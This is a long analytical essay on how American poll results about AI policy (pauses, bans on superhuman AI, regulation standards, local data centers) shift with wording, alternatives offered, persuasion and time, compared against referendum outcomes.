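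Bryson Gillette's published results on superhuman AI don't include an ambivalence score for each respondent. The firm could calculate a rough one from its existing data, because every respondent rated both benefits and risks. It could also count the people who called at least one reason on each side "very good", which would give a closer estimate of how many resemble Ruth. Comparing their overall positions with everyone else's would then show how much of the 64% came from people who were torn.

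## How far answers move with the wording and the options offered

Polls on the same AI policy can give different results because they differ in the wording of the question, the format of the answers, or the alternative that respondents compare the policy with. If wording or format changes the result, at least one of the polls is misleading, because the policy is the same. A shift caused by the alternative may not be a fault, because someone can prefer a policy to one alternative but not to another without changing their mind about the policy.

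### Forbidding and not allowing

The best-known wording effect comes from a split-ballot experiment, in which random groups get different versions of a question. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 62% of Americans asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy said no, while 46% of those asked whether it should forbid them said yes.

Forbidding something is the same as not allowing it, so among people with an opinion, the share who said "no" to allowing the speeches and the share who said "no" to forbidding them should add up to 100%. The shares were 75% and 46%, which add up to 121%, so at least 21% would have said "no" to both questions.

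Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s. Americans had become much more tolerant of such speeches, but the gap was still about 20 points. The gap was much smaller when they asked about X-rated films and cigarette advertisements, so the size of the effect depends on the subject.

In 1986, the psychologists Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz traced the gap to people who were indifferent. Forbidding and allowing both sound like strong steps, so people who don't care much reject both. Someone indifferent to superhuman AI might do the same, and would then be counted as an opponent in a poll on whether to allow it but as a supporter in a poll on whether to forbid it. If Rugg's 16-point gap applied to superhuman AI, and 58% of respondents would not allow companies to build it, only 42% would forbid it.

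### Middle options and agree-or-disagree statements

Schuman and Presser also found that offering a middle option typically raised the share who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points. These people came from both sides in similar proportions, so the ratio between the sides hardly changed. If a middle option took a fifth of each side in a poll that split 58% to 42%, the result would be about 46% to 34%. Opponents would still lead but would no longer be a majority. The gap between Gallup's and Quinnipiac's results on AI is a reason to doubt that both sides would lose people in equal proportion.

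Agree-or-disagree statements can distort answers more. Schuman and Presser asked one random group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% did. About 57% of another random group agreed with the opposite statement. When a third group had to choose between the two causes, 46% chose individuals.

The first two results add up to 117%, so at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements. This acquiescence was large enough to produce a majority for either side. The usual effect is probably smaller. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Jon Krosnick's 1999 estimate of around 10%.

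The Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience survey allows a similar check on AI policy. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed answers that 1,099 American adults gave in mid-2023. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and with the same statement beginning "I oppose". Agreement averaged 4.90 for the "support" version and 3.40 for the "oppose" version.

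Without acquiescence, the two averages should add up to 8. Suppose the true average for support is *m* and acquiescence adds *d* to every answer:

*m* + *d* = 4.90

(8 − *m*) + *d* = 3.40

Adding the equations gives 8 + 2*d* = 8.30, so *d* is 0.15 and *m* is 4.75. The neutral point is 4, so acquiescence accounts for about a sixth of the apparent lean towards slowing AI down.

The real effect of acquiescence may be even smaller, because respondents who skim past the word "oppose" will agree by mistake, which looks the same. Reversed statements are known to be harder to process. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how people rate AI responses on political issues, the only reversed statement correlated least with the others.

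### Different versions of a six-month pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in advanced AI development. On April 3, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In the question, YouGov said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, quoted their fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and gave no argument against a pause. Sixty-nine percent of respondents supported a pause.

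YouGov tested whether the one-sided wording had produced that result. Between April 7 and 11, it randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions of the question. One gave no arguments, one repeated the original wording, and one added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large economic and social benefits.

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, ran its own version later that month with 2,444 adults. It told respondents that only "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, gave other technology leaders' opposing view, and offered a neutral option.

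| Poll, April 2023 | Content of the question | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | Case for a pause | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, second poll | No arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, second poll | Case for a pause | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, second poll | Both sides | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
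| Rethink Priorities | Both sides, with a neutral option | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

Support in YouGov's three-way test varied by only 4 points. Each version went to about 333 people, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of 5 or 6 points, but it rules out one anywhere near as large as the gap between "forbid" and "not allow". *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly small difference in the Sentience Institute's survey, with 69.1% supporting a pause under YouGov's original wording and 65.9% under a version that gave the critics' view.

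This counts against the weaker version of the nonattitude view, in which people without opinions rely on cues in the question. Quoting a warning about risks to humanity should have changed such people's answers a lot. However, a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI is a mild proposal, and people may have found it easy to support whatever the arguments. Support for a permanent ban could depend more on the wording.

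Support fell by 8 points between YouGov's two polls even when the wording was identical, a bigger difference than any between the three versions. The second poll covered citizens only, came a week later and asked about causes of human extinction first. In 2023, Anthis and colleagues put the same three statements about bans to different samples, and support was 5 to 8 points higher in the survey with more questions about risks to humans. The rest of the questionnaire may therefore matter as much as the wording of a single question.

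In Rethink Priorities' poll, 20% of respondents chose the neutral option and another 4% said they didn't know, so 24% took no side. In YouGov's version, which had no neutral option, 20% said they were not sure. Most of the people who chose the neutral option would therefore probably have said they were not sure if it hadn't been offered. The milder description of the letter or the different sample could explain why support was 9 points lower and opposition 5 points higher than in YouGov's version. A majority still supported the pause.

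### When several things change at once

Other comparisons from the same period show much larger gaps. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm. It reported that a Monmouth University poll three months earlier had found 9% expecting more good, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts.

Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile robots to mind. Rethink Priorities also offered more gradations of good and harm. But the samples probably differed too. When the two organizations asked, in very similar words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, support was 55% in Monmouth's poll and 70% in Rethink Priorities'. That 15-point difference suggests that wording doesn't explain the whole gap on good and harm.

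Polls on banning sentient AI are another example. In the two 2023 surveys that Anthis and colleagues report, 61.5% and 69.5% of Americans supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024. Only 31% agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience (the ability to perceive and feel), and 41% disagreed.

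Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, could have raised the higher figures, but answers to two opposite statements in the 2024 survey suggest that it had little effect there. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents gave an average of 0.37 to the statement that developers should actively avoid building such systems and −0.35 to the statement that they should actively try to build them. The averages almost cancel out, as they should if acquiescence is low. The survey's scale also had a midpoint, which people with mild views could use, and many respondents saw statements proposing regulation or safeguards alongside the ban, which gave them a milder way to express concern. The two studies don't show how much each difference contributed.

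### One ban against two alternatives

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll gives a cleaner comparison, because the description of the ban stayed almost exactly the same while the alternative changed (full wording in the institute's *AI Toplines*, 2026). The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than today's, until research had proved them safe. Mandatory standards would require companies to build in safeguards, including some to stop AI from helping make biological weapons or evading human control. With no regulation, users alone would be responsible for illegal activity.

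In the poll, respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, standards to the ban by 66% to 21%, and standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. In each pairing, the rest were not sure.

Support for the ban fell by 42 points when the alternative was standards instead of no regulation. The drop was 47 points among Democrats (from 73% to 26%) and 38 among Republicans (from 56% to 18%). Stable preferences could explain this swing, and the three results together show what those preferences would have to be.

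We leave out the people who weren't sure and assume that everyone else has a fixed ranking of the three policies. We also assume that nobody ranks standards last, since they fall between the two extremes. Under these assumptions, only one mix of rankings reproduces all three results.

| Ranking, from best to worst | Share of people | Ban or no regulation | Standards or ban | Standards or no regulation |
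|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards, ban, no regulation | 55% | Ban | Standards | Standards |
| Ban, standards, no regulation | 24% | Ban | Ban | Standards |
| Standards, no regulation, ban | 12% | No regulation | Standards | Standards |
| No regulation, standards, ban | 9% | No regulation | Standards | No regulation |
| **Result** | | 79% for the ban | 76% for standards | 91% for standards |

The bottom row matches the poll. Among those who took a side, 79% chose the ban over no regulation (63 of 80), 76% chose standards over the ban (66 of 87), and 91% chose standards over no regulation (78 of 86).

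The match doesn't prove that people have fixed rankings, because a public that decided afresh on each question could produce the same totals. The toplines show no subsamples for these questions, so the same people appear to have answered all three, and the institute could check how many contradicted themselves. People contradict themselves if they prefer standards to the ban, the ban to no regulation, and no regulation to standards, or if they hold the reverse of all three preferences. Someone answering at random would do this a quarter of the time (2 of the 8 possible sets of answers). If hardly anyone did, the answers would look much more like real preferences.

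The AI Policy Institute interpreted support for the ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative" rather than a demand for prohibition. That fairly describes the largest group in the table. But those people still prefer a ban to no regulation, so the 63% would be the more relevant figure if a legislature had no prospect of passing standards.

Since 82% of respondents agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 66% chose standards over the ban, at least 48% (82 + 66 − 100) must have done both. These answers aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the ban would stop every system more powerful than today's, including many that are not smarter than humans.

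Acquiescence probably raised the 82% figure, but it can't explain all of it either. The survey had three agree-or-disagree statements about controlling AI, and agreeing was the pro-control answer to each. Even if 17% of respondents had agreed purely out of habit, as in Schuman and Presser's experiment, and all of them really disagreed, 65% would still have sincerely agreed.

### What respondents think "no" means

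A yes-or-no question on the ban would leave respondents to imagine what would happen without it. Of the four groups in the table, the 24% who rank the ban first would say "yes" whatever they imagined, and the 12% and 9% who rank it last would say "no". The 55% who rank it second would answer differently depending on whether they pictured standards or no regulation.

If a share *x* of that 55% pictured no regulation, support for the ban would be:

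24% + 55% × *x*

Support could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 79% without anyone's preferences changing. The ban would have a majority if at least 48% of the group pictured no regulation. News that Congress had abandoned an AI safety bill could create that majority, and news of a new safety law could undo it, without changing anyone's view of the ban itself.

The question is vague and people fill in the missing details differently, which is the kind of problem Achen described. This also makes polls hard to compare over time, because a rise in support for a ban could mean that people have become more afraid of AI or that they have lost hope of milder regulation.

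### The same test with data centers

The AI Policy Institute asked a parallel set of questions about new data centers in the respondent's community. When the options were to not allow data centers or to allow them with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose not to allow them and 21% chose to allow them. When the second option was instead to allow them with AI guardrails, the share against fell to 38%, and 47% chose the guardrails.

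The option to keep data centers out had the same wording both times, so the 19-point fall must come from the alternative or its description. The guardrails applied to the AI systems and included job protections such as retraining, but they would do nothing about a data center's noise or its use of water and electricity. Some people apparently objected to what companies would do in the data center, or saw a vote against it as a vote against unregulated AI.

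Opposition to data centers was nonetheless firmer than support for the ban on more powerful AI. Support for the local data center ban fell by a third (19 points out of 57) when respondents could choose guardrails instead, while support for the AI ban fell by two-thirds (42 out of 63). Yes-or-no questions would have made the two bans look about equally popular.

The AI Policy Institute's account of these results shows how easily changing the alternative can mislead readers. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims "majority support" for a data center with guardrails, but only 47% chose it over having no data center, which is a lead but not a majority. The release adds that majorities in both parties would accept such a data center. Those majorities come from a third question, in which the only other choice was a data center without regulation,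 so respondents couldn't reject both. When they could choose to have no data center, Democrats split 44% to 44%.

### The sponsor and its sample

The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but it has a position on the issues it asks about. Its *New Polling* (January 2026) quoted Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who referred to "our polling" and called for AI legislation "now".

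The June poll described the standards option as preventing frightening dangers and mentioned no costs. It mentioned no benefits of the no-regulation option, such as faster innovation, and that option got 8%. Lighter approaches did better in other questions, where they offered a benefit or at least some form of safety check. Helping American companies develop AI quickly got 19%, voluntary government review got 22%, and company-led safety standards got 24%. These approaches still lost heavily, so the slant in the June poll probably enlarged the majority for regulation without creating it.

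One of the survey's agree-or-disagree statements, which drew 84% agreement, asserted both that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. Someone who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to look into it had no suitable answer. This is hard to reconcile with the institute's claim that the survey contained "no advocacy-push items".

The institute weighted its opt-in sample to match the population on five characteristics and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. In 2023, it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with the same wording, and the results were similar. This suggests its panels are about as good as YouGov's. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the comparison can't show whether people who volunteer for online surveys differ from everyone else.

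These weaknesses affect the exact percentages more than how much answers changed with the alternative offered. The same people answered both questions, so an unusual sample could explain the 42-point difference only if it were unusual in a particular way. The description of the standards is a bigger concern, and a fairer test would give one advantage and one drawback for each of the three policies.

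### What people assume when the question is silent

An experiment by Dreksler and colleagues gives some evidence of what respondents imagine when a question leaves out the safeguards. They asked the public and a separate sample of AI researchers to imagine working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Respondents rated how much they supported the project.

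A random third of respondents got no more information. Another third learned that there were no safeguards or norms to reduce the chance of the AI having negative or painful experiences. The last third learned that there were safeguards.

| Information about safeguards | Public, support | Public, oppose | AI researchers, support | AI researchers, oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 42% | 34% | 54% | 20% |
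| No safeguards in place | 21% | 60% | 22% | 56% |
| Safeguards in place | 48% | 30% | 56% | 18% |

People who had no information answered much like those who learned that there were safeguards. Support differed by 6 points among the public, which could be chance, and hardly at all among the researchers. Learning that there were no safeguards halved support among the public and cut it by more than half among the researchers.

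The simplest explanation is that most people assume a company will take reasonable precautions unless they hear otherwise. Another is that people weren't thinking about safeguards, and the mention of painful experiences may have given them a new reason to object. But the version with safeguards also mentioned painful experiences, and support didn't fall. That favors the first explanation, though the safeguards could have offset the new worry.

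If people also assumed that superhuman AI would be regulated, a question that didn't mention safeguards would mostly measure support for regulated AI. Few of the 55% who rank a ban second would then picture unregulated AI as the alternative, so a yes-or-no poll would make a ban look unpopular. Yet when Anthis and colleagues asked Americans in 2023 about a ban on smarter-than-human AI without naming an alternative, 63% supported it.

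One reason could be that people don't extend the assumption to superhuman AI. The safeguards in the experiment protected the AI from suffering, not people from the AI, and respondents were imagining their own employer. In Bryson Gillette's September 2026 poll, 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over a superintelligent system. People who doubt anyone can control the technology may not expect safeguards to work, even if they assume companies will have some. A pollster could test this by repeating the experiment with superhuman AI and asking the group given no information what precautions they had pictured.

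## Whether the answers last, withstand argument and predict votes

A bill to ban superhuman AI could take years to pass, and companies that want to build the technology would campaign against the bill. A legislator might back it because 58% of voters in a September 2026 Bryson Gillette poll opposed building superintelligent AI. That legislator would be assuming that these voters will still be opposed next year, will stay opposed after hearing the case for building it, and care enough about the issue for it to affect their votes.

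### How a steady total can hide switching

Most pollsters survey a new sample for each poll. Suppose two polls, a year apart, both find 58% opposed to building superhuman AI and 42% in favor. Each row of the table describes a different population of 1,000 people that would produce both results.

| Amount of switching | Opposed both times | Opposed, then in favor | In favor, then opposed | In favor both times |
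|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 580 | 0 | 0 | 420 |
| Some | 430 | 150 | 150 | 270 |
| The maximum | 160 | 420 | 420 | 0 |

In the last row, 84% of people changed sides and the total didn't move. Two separate samples can't show which row is closest to the truth, because each person answers only once.

When the share of people giving an answer does change between polls, at least that many people, as a share of the public, must have switched to or from that answer. If *a*% give it in the first poll and *b*% in the second, the most that could have switched is *a* + *b* or 200 − *a* − *b*, whichever is smaller. When Gallup's figure for "more harm than good" rose from 31% to 39%, anywhere from 8% to 70% of the public could have switched to or from that answer.

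Anthis and colleagues kept people who had already taken the Sentience Institute's survey out of later rounds, which keeps the samples comparable but makes it impossible to follow individuals over time. Pew Research Center draws its samples from a standing panel, so it may have asked some people the same question more than once. But its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports only totals, with 50% more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52% a year later.

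### How the totals have moved

The most frequent measurements come from a tracker that the sociologist Jason Jeffrey Jones has run since April 18, 2024. Each day, an automated system recruits 11 new people from an online survey platform, and they report how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" (Jones, 2026, *Support for AI Development*). By May 31, 2026, 8,551 Americans had answered.

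On a scale from −3 to 3, average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30. Jones estimated that support rose until about April 18, 2025, and then fell at a rate of nearly one point a year. Because there were so few answers a day, the turning point could have been more than a month earlier or later. The decline was steeper among younger people. Respondents who explained their answers mentioned water or electricity much more often over time, so some of the considerations behind the answers were new.

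Jones concluded that the rapid development of AI has not yet made Americans want to pause it. That doesn't follow from average support being above zero, because a person can support further development and still want a pause first. Majorities in YouGov's 2023 polls supported a six-month pause.

Another series shows how easily an occasional survey can miss a turning point. Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans for its Pulse project from July to September 2024 and again from February to April 2025, when about 5,600 people took part. Worry about AI hardly changed. A randomly chosen respondent from the second survey had a 51% chance of being more worried than one from the first, counting ties as half. Agreement with statements about AI's dangers also barely changed. The second survey ended at about the time Jones's decline began.

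Surveys that compared 2025 with 2026 found a clearer change. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell by 4 points and the share without an answer fell by 7, so on balance most of the increase came from people who previously had no answer.

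| Source | Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Worry about AI "a fair amount" | 27% (July–September 2024) | 29% (February–April 2025) |
| Jones | Average support for developing AI, from −3 to 3 | 0.99 (April–May 2024) | 0.46 (May 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
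| Quinnipiac University | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |

Several independent surveys moved in the same direction, which wouldn't have happened if everyone had answered at random. At least some people were responding to events or to what they had heard about AI.

In 2023, Gallup had already found 40% expecting more harm than good from AI, so the increase in 2026 only returned the total to its earlier level. But among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Since the total was the same in both years, the share must have fallen among older people.

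### The same people, asked twice

Only a panel survey can show whether individuals keep their opinions, and there are few on AI. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed the same 114 people three times over more than a year and measured their positive and negative attitudes to AI separately. The average positive score fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and the average negative score from 3.45 to 3.17. Both kinds of feeling had weakened, but a single question about the balance of good and bad might have shown almost no change.

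The best panel evidence on AI policy is still the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, in which respondents' answers four months apart correlated at 0.55 on local data centers and 0.64 on AI's impact.

Annenberg also asked how often people had used AI in the past month and how much they had heard about it. Answers to these questions had correlations of 0.66 and 0.56, so opinions on AI's impact were about as consistent as people's reports of their own experience. Some people's use of AI will have changed in four months, which would lower the first correlation, but largely random opinions would still be unlikely to be this consistent.

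The published correlation also allows a rough estimate of how many people changed their minds about data centers as opposition rose from 49% to 61%. If the same correlation held when answers were grouped into opposed and not opposed, about 43% of people were opposed both times, 18% became opposed and 6% stopped being opposed. About 24% would have switched, compared with about 50% if the two answers had been unrelated. Reducing five answer options to two usually lowers a correlation, so the true share was probably somewhat higher.

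On these figures, three people became opposed for every one who stopped being opposed, an imbalance that random error alone would not produce. Opposition also rose slightly more among the panel members than in the full samples (12.5 points compared with 11.8), so the rise can't have come from a change in who took part.

Annenberg also asked the same people a question about regulation twice. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% the first time and 68% the second, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Annenberg did not publish the correlation for that question, so the similar totals don't show how many people changed their answers.

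No published panel appears to have asked the same people twice about building superhuman AI. The evidence on data centers is a poor substitute because people can picture a data center in their area, and many have heard neighbors argue about one. Annenberg's results make it unlikely that most opinions on AI are random, but the opinions campaigners cite most often could be much less stable than those researchers have tested.

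A pollster could fill this gap by interviewing the same people three times, which would help separate error from real change. Asking them for their reasons in the first interview would also show whether those who change their answers mostly have mixed considerations or none.

### Safety rules and the race with China

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters in which the polling company Change Research included that risk in its questions. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI. Republicans were less supportive of regulation than other voters, but more of them wanted it than opposed it.

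In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, a majority wanted to maintain America's lead in AI and slow China's development of it. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home, even if they made American companies less competitive. Two majorities of the same sample must overlap, so some voters wanted both the lead and the rules that might weaken it. Like Ruth, they had reasons on both sides, and many still chose safety when they had to pick.

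This is moderate evidence that support for regulation withstands a common objection. But the question mentioned only that the US might lose its lead, and opponents in a real campaign would describe the consequences. They might say that China would build superhuman AI first, without the American rules, leaving Americans with the same danger and less control over it. Someone who chose safety over competitiveness could find that argument much harder to dismiss, because it presents strict rules as the less safe option.

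Many voters may also have little information for weighing this drawback. In Annenberg's survey in early 2026, 30% of respondents were not sure how AI would affect American competition with China, the highest share without an answer among the 13 subjects in its surveys.

### Arguments about extinction

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test of arguments that AI is dangerous. Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran it in 2024 with about 570 Americans. They asked people how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, showed them one of eleven arguments, and then asked again.

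In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same, although many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments. In the main survey of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

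The difference between the first round and the main survey suggests that warnings about AI are much less persuasive when a counterargument follows immediately. But forty people is a small sample, and Grace and Young did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments. In YouGov's much larger, randomized test in 2023, adding the critics' view made almost no difference to support for a six-month pause. Perhaps people can doubt that extinction is likely and still think a short pause is sensible.

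The survey also gives reason to doubt that the changes in people's estimates reflected the quality of the arguments. One "argument" was only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to producing music. It was among the three that people found most compelling, but also among the three that did least to raise their estimates. People also changed their estimates more when they answered with a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

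Small average shifts in answers could mean that people had settled views or that they paid little attention to what they read. Either way, the shifts don't show how people would respond to a longer discussion.

### A conversation that moved opinion by 21 points

A much stronger form of persuasion produced a much larger effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describe an experiment on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided the participants into three groups for another eight weeks.

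In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of a basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but one of these groups finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change each person's mind.

To express the results as votes, Velez and colleagues counted people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month as voting for it and everyone else as voting against. The open conversation increased the chatbot's side's share of the vote by 21 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. Eight weeks of secret persuasion increased it by 1 point, which could have been chance.

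The open conversation's effect was large by the standards of such research. It moved attitudes by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12% of the scale's range. By comparison, PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that conversations of about six minutes moved Americans' support for presidential candidates by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. Voters usually know much more about presidential candidates than about a basic income.

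Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it gets little political attention and many Americans have no settled view of it. The same is probably true of superhuman AI, so a similar conversation could well move opinion on it about as much. If a chatbot argued for building superhuman AI to a public that was 58% opposed, and 21% of the opponents changed sides, opposition would fall to 46%, which is no longer a majority.

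But participants on both sides heard arguments against their own view. If 21% of the supporters of superhuman AI also changed sides after hearing the case against it, opposition would be about 55% instead of 46%. More than a fifth of the public would have switched sides, but the poll result would have moved by only 3 points. The experiment doesn't show that opinion on superhuman AI would shift sharply in a debate where both sides made strong arguments. Earlier experiments with competing frames suggest that the two sides' arguments would partly cancel out.

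It also doesn't show how long the 21 points would last, because participants answered immediately after the conversation. In a side experiment, the same researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a one-sided positive view. Three weeks later, about 60% of the effect remained. If the effect on basic income faded at the same rate, the 21 points would have fallen to about 13 by then.

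People who supported a basic income moved more than those who opposed it (0.42 standard deviations compared with 0.22), though the researchers had not planned that comparison. It may be easier to talk people out of a new policy than into one. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports the related result that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days but did not strengthen anyone's views. If this pattern is general, a campaign against a ban on superhuman AI would have an advantage over a campaign for one.

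The weak result for secret persuasion reflects how seldom people hear a sustained political argument in daily life. Although Velez and colleagues chose a subject that touches on work and money, 40% of the people in the secret group never had a conversation that mentioned a basic income. Public opinion on superhuman AI could therefore stay where it is for years, even if one good conversation would change many people's minds. Such stability would suggest that few people had heard the other side, and a legislator could learn little from it about whether opinion would hold once a well-funded campaign began.

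### How much people care

Attitude importance is how much a person cares about an issue, whichever side they take. Ruth, who thinks a great deal depends on superhuman AI, cares more about the issue than Dale, who expects it to make little difference. A forced-choice poll counts their answers equally, but Ruth is more likely to contact her representative or choose a candidate because of the issue.

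Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* completed on June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% of voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

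These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction was likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction was likely. Another 4% of voters ranked AI that high, which is about 5% of those who didn't think extinction was likely. Rounding could account for the difference, so believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no connection with ranking it as a top political issue.

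The headline's "don't care" is an overstatement. A voter who cares intensely about AI can still have to leave it out when only two issues are allowed and their family can't pay its rent or medical bills. Some people may also rank a danger low because they don't believe politicians can reduce it. But someone who sincerely expected extinction within their lifetime would have a powerful reason to put it first. The result suggests that many of the 27% either expected extinction in the distant future or had not thought through what their answer meant.

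Answers about an issue's importance depend on the question's format as much as answers about policy do. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC News poll from October 2026 in which 3% of voters named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. A few weeks later, a majority told exit pollsters that data centers had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. The NBC question allowed only one issue, while the exit poll let voters call data centers a major factor without ranking them above other issues.

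The exit polls also showed that a strong opinion can have little effect on a person's choice of candidate. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters who identified as Republicans opposed having a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Among all voters, those who opposed data centers mostly backed Democrats, though many would have done so anyway.

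The candidates' results are even harder to interpret. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. A race for governor involves many issues, so neither fact shows how many votes the data center issue changed.

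### Polls that overstated support

Voters in a referendum decide on one policy, and the result has legal consequences, so a referendum is a better test of a poll than a race between candidates. Two well-known cases show how much poll results can differ from the vote.

In 2017, the Sentience Institute found that 47% of American adults supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Since nearly all Americans eat meat, many supporters can't have considered what such a ban would mean. Rethink Priorities found support close to 15% when it ran its own versions of such questions. In November 2024, about 36% of Denver voters voted for a ban that would have closed the city's only slaughterhouse.

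Denver's result lies between the two poll results, but the city is more liberal than the country, so national support for a ban would probably have been lower than 36%. That makes the reworded questions look more accurate. The case is relevant to superhuman AI because the Sentience Institute also asked people to support or oppose a statement about banning smarter-than-human AI, and found 63% in favor in 2023.

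The gap is probably smaller for AI. People who eat meat would lose something they enjoy if slaughterhouses closed, whereas few people would notice an immediate loss if companies stopped trying to build superhuman AI. Some people may also say they disapprove of how farms treat animals because they feel they should. Rethink Priorities looked briefly for this kind of pressure in answers about an AI pause and found no sign of it in either direction.

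Polls on gun control differed widely from votes, even though the polls were well known and adequately worded. In 2016, national polls put support for background checks on private gun sales at around 85%. That November, Nevada approved a measure requiring these checks with just over 50% of the vote, and Maine rejected a similar one with 48% in favor. The large number of gun owners in both states can't plausibly account for a gap of 35 points or more.

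Attitude importance doesn't fully explain the gap either. Gun owners who oppose new rules often care more about the issue than supporters do, which matters a great deal when legislators count letters and donations. But each vote counts equally in a referendum, and these two took place during a presidential election, when most regular voters were at the polls. Many people who liked the idea of background checks must have voted against the measure or been less committed than the polls suggested.

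### The data center votes of 2026

Polls predicted votes on data centers much better. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local contests on November 3, all but the one in Harwood, North Dakota. They passed 27 measures to limit data centers or express opposition to them, including five complete bans, and defeated 13 that would have allowed or supported them. Voters had also favored limits in all six local contests earlier in the year.

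The margins were large. In Illinois advisory votes, nearly 80% of voters in Joliet and 83% in Chouteau Township rejected data centers, according to Miller (2026), *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*. Monterey Park, California, passed a permanent ban with 88% of the vote, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The margin was narrower in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where 66% voted to require public approval for the large tax districts that cities use to fund such projects, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

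| Proposal | Earlier poll results | Result of a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ban slaughterhouses | 47% in favor, or about 15% with different questions | 36% in favor in Denver (2024) |
| Require background checks on private gun sales | About 85% in favor | 48% in favor in Maine and just over 50% in Nevada (2016) |
| Allow new data centers locally | 61% opposed, 14% in favor | Nearly 80% opposed in Joliet (2026) |

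In Annenberg's figures in the last row, 81% of the people who took a side were opposed, almost exactly the result in Joliet. The close match is partly luck, because one is a national survey and the other a single city. Referendums also tend to take place where residents are already angry about a particular project. Still, there is no sign that opposition disappeared when people actually voted.

This evidence is stronger because opponents of data centers had to vote "yes" in 27 of the contests and "no" in 13, and they won both kinds. Unsure voters often vote "no" to keep things as they are, which may have hurt background checks in Maine and Nevada. That habit can't explain why people voted "yes" to new restrictions on data centers.

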